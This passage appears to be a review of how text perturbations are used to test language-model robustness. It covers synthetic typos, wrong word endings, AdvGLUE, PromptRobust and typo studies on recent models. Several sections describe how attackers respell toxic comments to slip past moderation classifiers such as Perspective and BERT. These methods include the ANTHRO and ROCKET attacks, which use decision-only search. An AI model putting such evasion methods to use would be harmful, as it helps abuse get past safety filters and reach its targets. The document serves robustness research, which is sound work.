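Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, got a better result by generating different errors. They left 60% of the training words unchanged and gave each of the others a random letter deletion, insertion, substitution or swap. They used natural errors only for testing. On German text with errors in 39% of the words, training on the synthetic errors raised BLEU from 12.5 to 23.3, recovering half of the loss the natural errors had caused. BLEU on clean text fell only from 34.2 to 33.5. The same training recovered 28% of the loss in French and 21% in Czech.

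Letter deletions mattered most. Without them, the German score dropped from 23.3 to 15.0, whereas leaving out swaps made almost no difference. This fits the large share of missing letters that Belinkov and Bisk had found. Karpukhin and colleagues suggest another reason, that deletions and insertions shift the remaining letters and so teach the network not to rely on their exact positions. Either way, computer-generated typos can substitute for human ones if they include the right kinds of errors.

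An error generator also has to make a realistic number of errors. Two errors in every five words is far more than most people make. When Karpukhin and colleagues put errors in 2.4% of the German words, BLEU fell by only 1.5 points, and training on generated errors recovered 0.2 points. The large losses in both studies are therefore poor estimates of how much the errors in an ordinary careless message affect these systems.

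Belinkov and Bisk tried correcting such errors with a spelling checker, which Zhang and colleagues expect to catch them. They accepted the first suggestion from Google's checker for every error it found, then ran the text through Google Translate. In German, BLEU rose from 18.6 to 25.0, still well below the 38.7 for clean text. In Czech, it fell slightly, from 12.3 to 11.2, because the checker often offered a long list of possible word forms. Newer checkers may well do better.

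Typos are also typical of only some informal writing. On Reddit posts, the training that Karpukhin and colleagues used barely changed the scores, which went from 23.6 to 24.1 for French into English and from 21.1 to 20.6 for English into French. Such posts have fairly few misspellings and differ from edited text in their new words, names, emoticons and shortened forms, such as "catho" for "catholique", which no random one-letter edit would produce.

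### Wrong word endings

Grammatical errors can be as common as typos. Tan, Joty and colleagues (2020) point out in *It's Morphin' Time! Combating Linguistic Discrimination with Inflectional Perturbations* that about two-thirds of the world's English speakers, more than 700 million people, speak it as a second language. Many of them vary the endings that mark tense and number, as do speakers of some English dialects.

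The Morpheus method goes through the nouns, verbs and adjectives in a sentence. For each one, it tries the other forms of the same word, usually fewer than five, and keeps the form that most increases the model's error. For example, it turned "When is the suspended team scheduled to return?" into "When are the suspended team schedule to returned?" This changed a question-answering model's output from "2018" to a prediction that there was no answer.

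Tan and colleagues compared this search with choosing the forms at random. The question-answering scores are F1, which here measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one on a scale from 0 to 100. The translation scores are BLEU.

| Model | Original text | Random forms | Searched forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained only on answerable questions | 93.1 | 90.9 | 82.8 |
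| BERT, trained on some unanswerable questions | 81.2 | 74.1 | 57.5 |
| Transformer, English to French | 43.2 | 30.4 | 20.6 |

All the questions in this comparison had answers. BERT did much worse if its training data had included unanswerable questions, because wrong word endings then made it more likely to predict that a question had no answer. This illustrates the risk that a model trained to reject broken sentences will reject a language learner's answerable question.

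Tan and colleagues showed workers 130 of the most damaging examples from each task to find out whether anyone would write such sentences. For the questions, native speakers of US English thought that a native speaker could have written 12%, an experienced second-language speaker 43% and a beginner 32%. They thought no human would have written the other 14%. They rated 84% of the altered questions as at least somewhat likely to mean the same as the originals.

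A sentence that a beginner could write may still be rare in beginners' writing. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that Morpheus finds the errors that hurt the model, which need not be the ones learners make, and that some of its output is unrealistic. Nearly half of the examples that workers found implausible had "is" or "are" changed to "am" or "been". The random forms aren't a sample of learners' English either, since they can replace every noun, verb and adjective in a sentence. The study makes a good case for testing models on wrong word endings, but its scores don't estimate how much worse these models work for second-language speakers.

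Reviewers of Tan and colleagues' paper suggested running a grammar corrector first, the remedy Zhang and colleagues have in mind. Tan and colleagues agree that this would probably help, but reply that it would also double the computing needed for each text, and that an institution short of money might prefer to let its minority users have worse service. Training the model on wrong word endings adds no computing once the model is in use. After one pass of such training, SpanBERT, a relative of BERT, scored 82.8 against a new search for wrong endings that mislead it, up from 69.5, while its score on clean questions fell from 88.5 to 86.8.

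### Typos in messages to a doctor

Errors are usually more serious in medical advice than in translation or question answering. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the way a patient writes changes the medical advice a model gives. It used 61 cancer cases with patients' questions, written by GPT-4, and 147 health questions from Reddit. None involved a condition specific to one sex.

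The researchers altered each text in nine ways. They used simple rules to add typos, extra spaces or exclamation marks, or to change the capitalization. The typos and extra spaces represent patients with limited English or little experience with computers. They used a language model, Llama-3-8B, to change or remove the patient's gender or to rewrite the message in an uncertain or "colorful" tone. They then ran each version at least three times through GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med. From the responses, they recorded whether the patient should manage at home, come in for a visit, or receive a resource such as a laboratory test.

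The table gives the average differences from the unaltered messages, in percent.

| Change to the message | Changed advice on managing at home | Less care: managing at home | Less care: visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| typos | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) | 1.9 |
| extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| uncertain tone | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| colorful tone | 12.9 | 6.5 | 3.8 |

MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* describes the main result as a 7 to 9 percent increase in suggestions that patients look after themselves, which is not quite what the paper measured. Its figure of 7.0 for typos counts changes in advice, most of which did not add up to a clear shift toward less care. Extra spaces gave better evidence of such a shift and also led to about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones.

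The larger effect of a colorful tone is harder to interpret. In the cancer cases, the colorful rewrites were about 15% longer than the originals, and a more dramatic description might reasonably make a complaint sound more or less serious. Context-blind edits, such as a typo or an extra space, are the cleaner test here because they are less likely to change what the right advice is.

Human readers seem less affected. According to MIT News, the researchers' follow-up work found that the same changes did not affect clinicians' accuracy. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) also compares models with physicians. When it removed the patient's gender, physicians averaged 83.5% accuracy, and five models scored between 55.4% and 82.8%. Removing gender doesn't introduce an error, though, so those figures don't show how newer models handle typos.

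A nurse would notice the misspellings in a message about chest pain but would not discard the message because of them. Critics who call such edits unrealistic overlook cases like this.

### Missing words

Random word deletion has much weaker support as a model of real writing than typos or wrong endings do. Belinkov and Bisk's natural errors replace one word with another, Morpheus changes endings, and Gourabathina and colleagues add typos and spaces. None of these studies counts how often writers leave a word out.

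Hurried writers and language learners probably drop articles and other short grammatical words much more often than nouns or adjectives, whereas random deletion removes every word with equal probability. Dropping those short words usually doesn't change the text's correct label.

For dictated text, the standard measure of speech recognition errors offers a way to find a realistic rate:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

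N is the number of words spoken, and S, D and I are the numbers of words the program substitutes, deletes and inserts. The tester can measure D/N for the program in question and see which words it tends to delete. If D/N were 2%, a five-word review would lose at least one word about 10% of the time. The same comparison works for scanned pages, with the printed text in place of the spoken words.

A test that deletes 10% of all words at random needs support from a figure like this to count as a simulation of dictation or careless typing. Without that support, a fall in accuracy shows only that the model is sensitive to missing words.

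### Respelling on purpose

Some people misspell words so that a program will misread them. For *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) collected more than 600,000 deliberate respellings and ordinary errors from 18 million sentences, many of which came from hateful or toxic comments. People stretch words ("diiirty"), split them with hyphens ("de-pres-sion") and use capitals to add an insult ("democRATs").

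The ANTHRO attack finds respellings by sound. It gives each word a code based on its first letters and the consonants that follow, treating "0" as "o" and "@" as "a". Two words are candidates to replace each other if they share a code and are close in Levenshtein distance, as "republikan" and "republican" are. The attack then replaces the words that most affect the classifier's output, much as TextBugger does, but it uses only spellings that someone has already written.

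Le and colleagues tested how realistic attacks are by generating each one's misspellings of over 3,000 offensive words and searching for them in 34 million comments on news sites. They found 7.1% of TextBugger's misspellings, 0.13% of VIPER's and 55.7% of ANTHRO's. In a smaller check of five common insults on Reddit, at least 50 people had used 51.6% of TextBugger's versions and 82.4% of ANTHRO's. ANTHRO was bound to do well, since its spellings came from similar comments. TextBugger's low figure is more informative, although people may still make typos that don't appear in the sample.

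Le and colleagues also showed readers a toxic comment and two altered versions of it, one from each attack. Both versions had fooled BERT. Readers chose which version better kept the meaning and which one a person was more likely to have written. In the table, 0.5 means no preference and 1 means that readers always preferred ANTHRO.

| Readers | Better keeps the meaning | More likely written by a person |
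|---|---|---|
| crowd workers | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| professional annotators | 0.75 | 0.70 |

Each figure is based on only about 50 judgments, but all four are clearly above 0.5. Readers said that ANTHRO's versions looked like genuine typos and kept the sound of the word, and they preferred "faiilure" to "faioure", for example. The study compares the two attacks only with each other, so it doesn't show that readers would mistake ANTHRO's comments for unaltered ones.

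Real respellings were also harder to correct. Adding the spelling corrector NeuSpell to the classifiers' other defenses lowered the average success rate of TextBugger by 14.7 percentage points, but that of ANTHRO, which uses real respellings, by only 7.5. One reason is that correctors often search for words within a few edits of the misspelling, and a writer can exceed that limit by repeating letters.

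Misspellings harm a deployed system much more when someone searches for the worst ones. Le and colleagues tested Perspective, a service that publishers use to detect toxic comments. Its score fell from 0.95 to 0.82 when they respelled up to half of the words at random, and to 0.12 when they combined ANTHRO's and TextBugger's misspellings and searched for the most damaging ones. They call this score precision, but it is presumably the share of toxic comments that the service detected, since all 200 test comments were toxic.

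### Attackers who don't need to hide

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) argue in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* that an attack doesn't have to look natural. Someone posting abuse wants to get past the filter and have the target understand the insult. If the target notices the odd spelling, that doesn't affect either aim. Chen and colleagues therefore prioritize fooling the detector, preserving the message and using few queries over small edits and good grammar.

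ROCKET is a simple attack built from tricks that real users employ. It adds distracting words to the text, then inserts spaces or stray characters, as in "foo lish" and "foo^lish", or deletes, swaps and substitutes letters at random. It relies only on whether the filter accepts or rejects the text, since a real platform would not reveal the filter's confidence scores. The table compares ROCKET with other attacks on a BERT classifier under the same condition, including DeepWordBug at two strengths.

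| Attack | Success rate, hate speech | Queries per text | Toxic meaning kept (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 10.4% | 78 | 0.87 |
| BERT-Attack | 56.8% | 139 | 0.35 |
| DeepWordBug, weaker | 56.4% | 21 | 1.45 |
| DeepWordBug, stronger | 85.4% | 22 | 1.03 |
| ROCKET | 72.4% | 19 | 1.98 |

BERT-Attack often got past the filter by changing the meaning of the message, so it wouldn't help someone who wants to insult a particular person. ROCKET almost always preserved the meaning. Misspelling can also obscure the message. At the higher of its two strengths, DeepWordBug made more edits and fooled the classifier more often, but preserved less of the meaning.

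These crude methods don't work everywhere. ROCKET succeeded only 1.1% of the time on one collection of spam and 6.5% on another, and no other attack exceeded 2.2%. Chen and colleagues also concede that spam and fake news get a better response when they are fluent. An email that imitates a bank has to convince its reader as well as the filter, so Zhang and colleagues' objection still applies to it.

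Another part of the case for crude attacks is now weaker. *From Hero to Zéroe* (2020) calls synonym and paraphrase attacks implausible for spammers and social media users, who would need inside knowledge of the model to find the right words. Chen and colleagues similarly doubted that ordinary attackers would have a paraphrasing program. Anyone with a chatbot now has one, and rewriting attacks no longer need the target model's confidence scores. Misspelling still takes less effort, but people without technical skills can now use rewriting attacks too.

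### Matching the perturbation to the writer

Whether an edit is realistic depends on who writes the text and who checks it before it reaches the model. If an editor has corrected the spelling and grammar, fluent substitutions and paraphrases are the better test of robustness, provided that people have confirmed that the original label is still correct.

| Setting | Perturbation that represents it | Main fault | How to choose the edits |
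|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary users | missing, extra, swapped or neighboring letters | misspelling | at random, at the rate real users make them |
| second-language writers | wrong endings and spellings based on sound | grammatical error, misspelling | from collections of learners' errors |
| deliberate respelling | collected respellings, added spaces and symbols | misspelling | by a search that sees only the model's decision |
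| text checked by an editor | context-aware substitutions and paraphrases | possible change of meaning or unnatural wording | at random for ordinary variation, by search for attackers |

Many systems face more than one of these settings. A restaurant review site gets hurried typing, learners' English and fake reviews polished with a chatbot. Its operators should test their model on each separately, since a model that handles keyboard typos may still fail on misspellings based on how words sound.

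## How the choice of perturbation changes measured robustness

A model can do well on one kind of perturbation and badly on another. Some benchmarks apply several kinds to the same models, which shows how much a robustness score depends on the choice of perturbation.

### Fourteen attacks on the same models

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, built an early benchmark of this type, known as AdvGLUE. It covers five tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests: sentiment analysis, spotting duplicate questions and three forms of natural language inference. The 14 attack methods fall into three groups:

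- **Word-level attacks** add typos with TextBugger or replace words with TextFooler, BERT-Attack and similar methods.
- **Sentence-level attacks** restructure a sentence or append a distraction, such as a random web address or "and true is true".
- **Human-written examples** come from earlier datasets, including one in which people tried to fool a model.

The researchers ran the automatic attacks against BERT, RoBERTa and a group of RoBERTa models. They kept an example only if all three misclassified it, and dropped word-level examples with more than 15% of the words changed. Five crowd workers then labeled each remaining example, which stayed in the benchmark if at least four of them gave it the original label.

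About 90% of the generated examples failed either the automatic checks or human annotation. The automatic checks removed 60–80% of the examples for failing to fool the other models or changing too many words, neither of which makes an example invalid. The annotators rejected roughly 50–70% of the examples that reached them, 30–40% because they disagreed with each other and 20–30% because they chose a different label. Wang and colleagues' own breakdown therefore doesn't support their summary, which attributes the 90% failure rate to examples that changed the meaning or misled the annotators.

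The table gives attack success rates before and after all this filtering.

| Attack | Sentiment, before | Sentiment, after | MNLI inference, before | MNLI inference, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 88.1% | 8.9% | 69.4% | 8.9% |
| TextFooler | 95.4% | 9.0% | 61.5% | 1.6% |
| BERT-Attack | 39.8% | 4.0% | 65.0% | 2.6% |

On MNLI, the three attacks look about equally strong before filtering, but afterwards TextBugger's success rate is nearly six times TextFooler's. On sentiment, the two have about the same success rate after filtering. One likely reason for the difference is that a loose synonym often leaves a review's sentiment intact but can easily change whether one sentence follows from another.

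Wang and colleagues then tested other models on the finished benchmark. These are accuracies averaged over the tasks:

| Model | TextFooler | Typos | BERT-Attack | Restructured sentences | Distractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 42.0% | 32.0% | 45.2% | 44.9% | 24.2% |
| ELECTRA | 43.1% | 45.1% | 48.0% | 43.5% | 33.3% |
| RoBERTa | 56.5% | 57.2% | 60.5% | 50.5% | 41.9% |
| T5 | 60.0% | 67.9% | 64.6% | 50.5% | 42.2% |
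| ALBERT | 66.7% | 67.6% | 73.5% | 63.8% | 49.1% |
| DeBERTa | 65.1% | 74.9% | 68.0% | 57.4% | 47.2% |

DeBERTa leads ALBERT by seven points on typos but trails it by more than five on BERT-Attack's substitutions, so which model appears more robust depends on the perturbation used.

The ranking of the attacks depends on the models, too. Typos were the hardest of the three word-level attacks for BERT and the easiest for DeBERTa. On average, typos did slightly less damage than TextFooler across these six models, but slightly more when four models with robustness training are included.

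AdvGLUE scores measure accuracy on a fixed set of examples, not accuracy under attack. The automatic word-level examples were selected because they fooled BERT and RoBERTa, so DeBERTa's 74.9% on typos is its accuracy on unusually harmful typos. It would presumably do better on ordinary typos, but a search aimed at DeBERTa itself might lower its accuracy much further.

### Edits to the instruction

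A large language model usually receives an instruction as well as the text to be judged. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, perturbed the instruction and left the text alone. One altered instruction can spoil the answers to a whole dataset, so their search looked for edits that did the most damage across all the examples at once. They measured the damage as

performance drop = 1 − (score with altered instruction / score with original instruction)

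They used seven attacks on 13 datasets. Besides character and word attacks, they appended the same kinds of distraction as AdvGLUE. They also wrote instructions in six other languages and translated them into English. The table shows the average drop, with separate figures for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and a set of mathematics problems.

| Attack | All datasets | MMLU | Mathematics |
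|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger (characters) | 21% | 21% | 18% |
| DeepWordBug (characters) | 17% | 12% | 14% |
| TextFooler (words) | 31% | 21% | 49% |
| BERT-Attack (words) | 33% | 40% | 42% |
| random strings appended | 12% | 13% | 15% |
| "and true is true" appended | 11% | 3% | 13% |
| translated instructions | 22% | 20% | 23% |

Word substitutions did the most harm on average and distractions the least. In AdvGLUE, by contrast, distractions were the hardest automatic perturbation for all six models in the table above. The two tests used different models and also put the distraction in different places. A phrase like "and true is true" becomes part of the statement the model has to judge when it follows a hypothesis, but is easier to ignore when it follows an instruction.

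The word-level figures may include invalid changes, because a wrong synonym in an instruction can alter the task. In a human study, at least 85% of participants found the altered instructions acceptable, and the researchers report that excluding the unacceptable ones did not change their conclusions.

The drop also varied widely for both word-level attacks, with a standard deviation about as large as the average. Adding three worked examples to the instruction reduced the average drop across all attacks from about 33% to 21%.

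*PromptRobust* measured an average performance drop of 8% for both GPT-4 and UL2, an open model from Google, but it tested them differently. It searched for instructions that harmed UL2, while for GPT-4 it reused the ones that had harmed ChatGPT, because a new search would have cost too much. Such instructions don't transfer well between models. The ones BERT-Attack found for ChatGPT lowered performance by only 8% on UL2 and 5% on T5-large, another open model. GPT-4's result is therefore weak evidence of how it would have withstood a search of its own, as *PromptRobust* acknowledges.

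### Typos in current models

Larger models tend to be less affected by typos. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested small models that make quick decisions. A 20% typo rate changed 16.0% of decisions for a 0.8-billion-parameter model, 8.0% for a 4-billion-parameter version and 6.0% for a different model with 9 billion parameters.

The task mattered at least as much as model size. Typos lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 12 and 16 points on two inference datasets, but the same typos changed at most 3% of its decisions on descriptions of medical cases. Those descriptions contained several clues to the same answer, so the model could lose one and still reach the same decision.

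Frontier models still lose accuracy when characters are edited. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4, since superseded, with reasoning off and with reasoning set to high. They changed one character in each of 10% of the words, either replacing it with the character on an adjacent key or swapping it with the character next to it. The tasks were yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), physical common sense (PIQA), choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) and grade-school mathematics (GSM8K). The table shows the loss of accuracy in percentage points, with a minus sign for a gain.

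| GPT-5.4 setting | Edit | BoolQ | PIQA | HellaSwag | GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no reasoning | adjacent key | 11 | 16 | 6 | 4 | 9 |
| no reasoning | swapped letters | 1 | 7 | −3 | 15 | 5 |
| high reasoning | adjacent key | 19 | 8 | 23 | 9 | 15 |
| high reasoning | swapped letters | 3 | 1 | 8 | 23 | 9 |

Adjacent-key errors did more harm than swaps on average, but swaps did far more harm in mathematics. A benchmark that tested only one kind of typo would have been misleading about the effect of the other.

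Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning amplifies the damage from perturbations. The averages support this, but on PIQA the model's performance dropped less with reasoning than without it. With only 100 examples per task, a gap of a few points on one task could easily be due to chance.

The open models were tested on 1,000 examples per task, so their results are more reliable. On GSM8K, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell from 84.5% to 70.6% with adjacent-key typos and to 56.9% with swaps. With inserted fillers such as "um" and "you know", its accuracy was 84.0%.

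Other 2026 tests also found that the effect of typos depends on the task and the model. *LANTERN* (2026) reports that accuracy on MMLU fell steadily as typos increased, but that typos had no clear effect on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. It explains that the difficulty of the questions affects accuracy more than the typos do. The small models tested may instead have been so close to guessing on GPQA that typos could not lower their accuracy much further.

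*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) put a typo in every second, third or fourth word of legal questions. All three models got worse, but by different amounts, and the preliminary results suggest that typos could change which model ranks first.

### Typos in twelve languages

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, tested 18 open models on typos that imitate real typing errors in 12 languages. Their program, MulTypo, bases the typos on each language's keyboard layout. It alters longer words more often and swaps two letters only if a typist would type them with different hands. In English, readers judged 10.0 of 15 sentences with these typos natural, compared with 4.8 when the program did not use the keyboard layout.

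The Qwen models' accuracy on XNLI, a multilingual inference test, barely changed when 10% of the words had typos. Their accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from about 40% on clean text to about 27% at a typo rate of 70%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that tasks requiring reasoning are more vulnerable to typos.

Those two results come from very different noise levels, so they don't show this by themselves. A closer comparison exists for one model, Gemma 3 4B, in four languages. Raising the typo rate from 10% to 70% lowered its accuracy from 55.8% to 43.2% in inference and from 53.8% to 38.8% in mathematics. The losses, 13 and 15 points, are similar. But guessing would score 33% in inference, which has three labels, and almost nothing in mathematics, where the answer is a number. The model therefore lost 56% of its advantage over guessing in inference and 28% in mathematics. Inference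 looks more robust partly because even guessing would score 33%.

Larger models were somewhat more robust to typos. With a 10% typo rate, the smallest Gemma model lost 9.9% of its average score and the largest lost 3.7%, but the smallest and largest Qwen models both lost 5.7%.

### Paraphrases and missing words

Rewording usually does less harm than deleting words, at least when the rewording isn't chosen to cause errors. *GLARE* (2026) tested a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to turn English questions into database queries. Replacing words with synonyms had no effect on its accuracy, while dropping words did the most damage of seven perturbations. This comparison is unfair because no model can recover the intended query if, for example, "kitchen" is deleted from a question about the number of chairs in the kitchen.

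Paraphrases can still cause failures when a program searches for ones that do. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) trains a model to reword factual questions so that another model gets them wrong, and counts only rewordings that keep the original meaning. The rewordings that caused errors were about as long and as grammatically complex as those that didn't, so length and grammatical complexity don't explain the failures.

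### Why the scores diverge

#### Different edits stress different parts of a model

A misspelling mainly tests whether the model can recover a word from unfamiliar pieces. A synonym is a familiar word and tests whether the model understands it in context. Deleting a word tests whether the model can do without the information that word carried.

In *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) studied words with scrambled inner letters. They put the inner letters of every word in alphabetical order, which makes a few words identical, such as "form" and "from". Only 1,372 of the 1.09 million distinct words in a large collection of British English matched another word in this way. When the researchers hid one of these words and left the rest of the sentence unscrambled, BERT used the context to prefer the correct word over its match 96.6% of the time.

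Sperduti and Moreo also trained two small versions of BERT from scratch, one on normal text and one on scrambled text. After equal training, their average GLUE scores were 0.712 and 0.675. With four times as much training, the scrambled version reached 0.709, though it remained worse at judging grammar. Scrambling therefore destroys little of the information that these tasks need, and an ordinary model's trouble with scrambled words comes largely from the unfamiliar word pieces. Sperduti and Moreo did not test recent large models.

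Unfamiliar word pieces explain only part of the loss in accuracy. Zhu and colleagues tested Llama-3.3-70B on 100 mathematics problems, applying each kind of error to 10% of the words. It scored 95% on clean text, 93% with words replaced by homophones, 91% with characters that scanners tend to confuse, 90% with adjacent-key typos and 79% with swapped letters. The scanning errors broke up the most words but did much less harm than the swaps. They suggest that models have already seen the pieces that scanning errors leave.

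Measured robustness also depends on where the edit falls. In problems with an irrelevant sentence added, swapping letters in the relevant part lowered the scores of four open models by 21.0 points on average, compared with 2.5 points for swaps in the irrelevant part.

Heavily distorted text can also be easier for a strong model to handle than text with a few typos. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) distorted problems from the AIME mathematics competition in 13 ways, such as reversing every word or writing the text in a zigzag. They told the models how to undo each distortion and checked that a program could recover the original. GPT-5.4 lost only 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%, while the worst open model lost 54%.

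GPT-5.4 lost 23 points in grade-school mathematics when 10% of the words had swapped letters. The zigzag keeps every number intact and comes with a decoding rule, whereas swapping digits inside a number leaves no sign that the number has changed.

#### Wrong labels count as model errors

Swapping two characters in "Ann has 15 apples" can give "Ann has 51 apples". The new sentence has no spelling or grammatical errors, but the original answer is now wrong, so a model that solves the new problem correctly is marked wrong.

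Zhu and colleagues tested swaps on mathematics problems that four open models had originally solved. Swaps that changed a number made the answer wrong 77% of the time, compared with 33% for other swaps. The researchers treat numbers as evidence that the model cannot replace, and note that the altered number looks valid. This is a good reason to count these cases as changes of meaning rather than model errors.

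Wrong labels can't explain the whole loss, given the 33%. Zhao and colleagues made MulTypo skip numbers, whether written as digits or words, and still found large losses in mathematics.

Scoring rules can also count refusals as errors. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52% in the tests by Golikov and colleagues, mostly because it refused to answer many of the distorted prompts. A refusal is unhelpful to the user, but it doesn't show that the model couldn't read the text or solve the problem.

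#### A stronger search finds more failures

*Hallucination-R1* reports two counts: how often a single paraphrase causes an error, and how often at least one of five does. Suppose that each paraphrase has a 10% chance of causing an error, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of five does is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

The same model would then appear to fail on 10% or 41% of questions, depending on how failures are counted. In practice, the 41% figure would probably be lower, because a model that fails on one paraphrase of a hard question tends to fail on the others too.

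PromptRobust's word attacks and GLARE's synonyms give such different impressions of robustness partly because PromptRobust searched for the most harmful words, while GLARE measured the effect of synonyms without such a search.

#### Noise rates are not comparable

A typo rate of 20% can mean that one word in five contains an error or that one character in five is wrong. In the second case, about two-thirds of five-letter words would contain at least one error (1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%).

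Even if two tests alter the same share of words, the damage can differ. Zhao and colleagues compared three sources of errors on the same model, Gemma 3 4B, in mathematics:

| Source of errors | 10% rate | 40% rate | 70% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| random letters, no keyboard | 46.9% | 26.0% | 12.0% |
| corrections in Wikipedia | 53.3% | 36.2% | 16.4% |
| MulTypo | 53.8% | 42.7% | 38.8% |

At 70%, the model scored more than three times as high with MulTypo as with random letters. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because the training text contained realistic typos. But the Wikipedia errors were made by real people, and at 70% they lowered the score almost as much as random letters did. Some of the Wikipedia errors replace a word with one that has a different meaning, so a few of the labels may be wrong. At 10%, which is closer to how often people make typos, MulTypo and the Wikipedia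 errors gave nearly the same score.

The tests also differ in which part of the prompt they alter. Zhao and colleagues put typos only in the question or text, and PromptRobust altered only the instruction. A user who types carelessly will make mistakes in both parts.

### Correcting a success rate for invalid changes

Suppose that a model answers 100 inputs correctly. An attack finds a change that alters the answer to 80 of them, so the apparent attack success rate is 80%. People then read the 80 altered texts and find that 30 no longer deserve their original label. That leaves 50 valid successes:

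valid success rate = (successes − invalid successes) / correctly answered inputs = (80 − 30) / 100 = 50%

The model is at least 50% vulnerable, but the true figure may be higher. The attack stopped searching on each of those 30 inputs as soon as it found an invalid change. If a filter had rejected that change, the search would have continued and might have found a valid one. Discarding the 30 treats them as having withstood the attack, although nobody has tested that.

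If a new search found valid changes for 12 of the 30, the rate would be 62%. If it found them for all 30, the rate would be 80%. A stronger search might also succeed on some of the 20 inputs that the first attack failed to break, so the rate could exceed 80%.

Excluding the 30 inputs instead gives 50/70, or 71%, but this assumes that they would have turned out like the other 70. They may be harder to attack validly, since the search reached an invalid change first.

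Testers rarely have time to check every success. They can check a random sample and multiply:

valid success rate ≈ apparent success rate × share of sampled successes that are valid

The corrected rate here is 80% × 62.5% = 50%. With a sample of only 40 texts, the share of valid ones would be uncertain by about 15 points either way, so that rate could plausibly be from 38% to 62%.

This correction can change which attack looks stronger. Suppose a misspelling attack on the same model succeeds on only 60 inputs, but just 3 of the altered texts are invalid. Its valid success rate is 57%, higher than the first attack's 50%. A similar change occurred with TextBugger and TextFooler on MNLI, although AdvGLUE's filtered rates are more conservative lower bounds because they also exclude valid examples that failed to fool every model.

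The best remedy is to check validity during the search, so that the attack can try another change when one is invalid. Automatic filters do this imperfectly. If the strict filters that Morris and colleagues used reject some valid synonyms, the very low success rates they obtained are lower bounds.

### Training on unrealistic examples

If misspellings and substitutions test different things, training on one may not protect against the other. This matters in practice because misspellings are faster to generate. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) reports 0.15 seconds for each DeepWordBug example, which uses misspellings, and 0.7 seconds for each TextFooler example, which uses substitutions.

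One study treated DeepWordBug's output as unrealistic and TextFooler's and PWWS's as realistic. To support this, it filtered the successful adversarial examples with LanguageTool, which removed 87.4% of DeepWordBug's and 7.3% of TextFooler's.

They trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, for one pass on clean text and four on altered text. They then attacked it with TextFooler and PWWS. The table shows the share of altered texts that each version classified correctly.

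| Dataset | Training | Clean text | Attacked by TextFooler | Attacked by PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| film reviews | clean only | 83.7% | 5.5% | 12.2% |
| film reviews | DeepWordBug | 83.4% | 9.3% | 19.6% |
| film reviews | TextFooler | 80.5% | 17.7% | 27.5% |
| offensive tweets | clean only | 81.0% | 11.6% | 18.5% |
| offensive tweets | DeepWordBug | 77.1% | 19.2% | 28.0% |
| offensive tweets | TextFooler | 78.5% | 43.2% | 45.0% |
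| news stories | clean only | 89.6% | 16.1% | 32.4% |
| news stories | DeepWordBug | 89.8% | 17.3% | 39.9% |
| news stories | TextFooler | 89.9% | 26.1% | 45.7% |

Training on misspellings helped in every case, but it achieved only 12–56% of the improvement from training on TextFooler's examples. Generating four times as many misspellings did not close the gap. Dyrmishi and colleagues compared the model's internal representations of the two kinds of example and found that DeepWordBug's misspellings were clustered more closely than TextFooler's examples, so extra misspellings were mostly similar to those the model had already seen.

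The experiment is better evidence about misspellings and substitutions than about realism. TextFooler counts as realistic here, although Morris and colleagues had shown that its output often changes the meaning or breaks the grammar. LanguageTool also misses many wrong word endings, so its 7.3% figure makes TextFooler look more natural than it is. A model trained on substitutions has an obvious advantage when tested on more substitutions. A fairer test of realism would train one model on random misspellings and another on misspellings people have actually made, then test both on new human errors.

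Some of the protection from TextFooler may be undesirable. If a training review has "impossible" replaced with "conceivable" but keeps its original label, the model learns to ignore a change it should notice. It will then score better against TextFooler, because the test contains similar wrong labels. Dyrmishi and colleagues did not have people check the labels of the altered texts, so their results can't separate this effect from a real gain in robustness.
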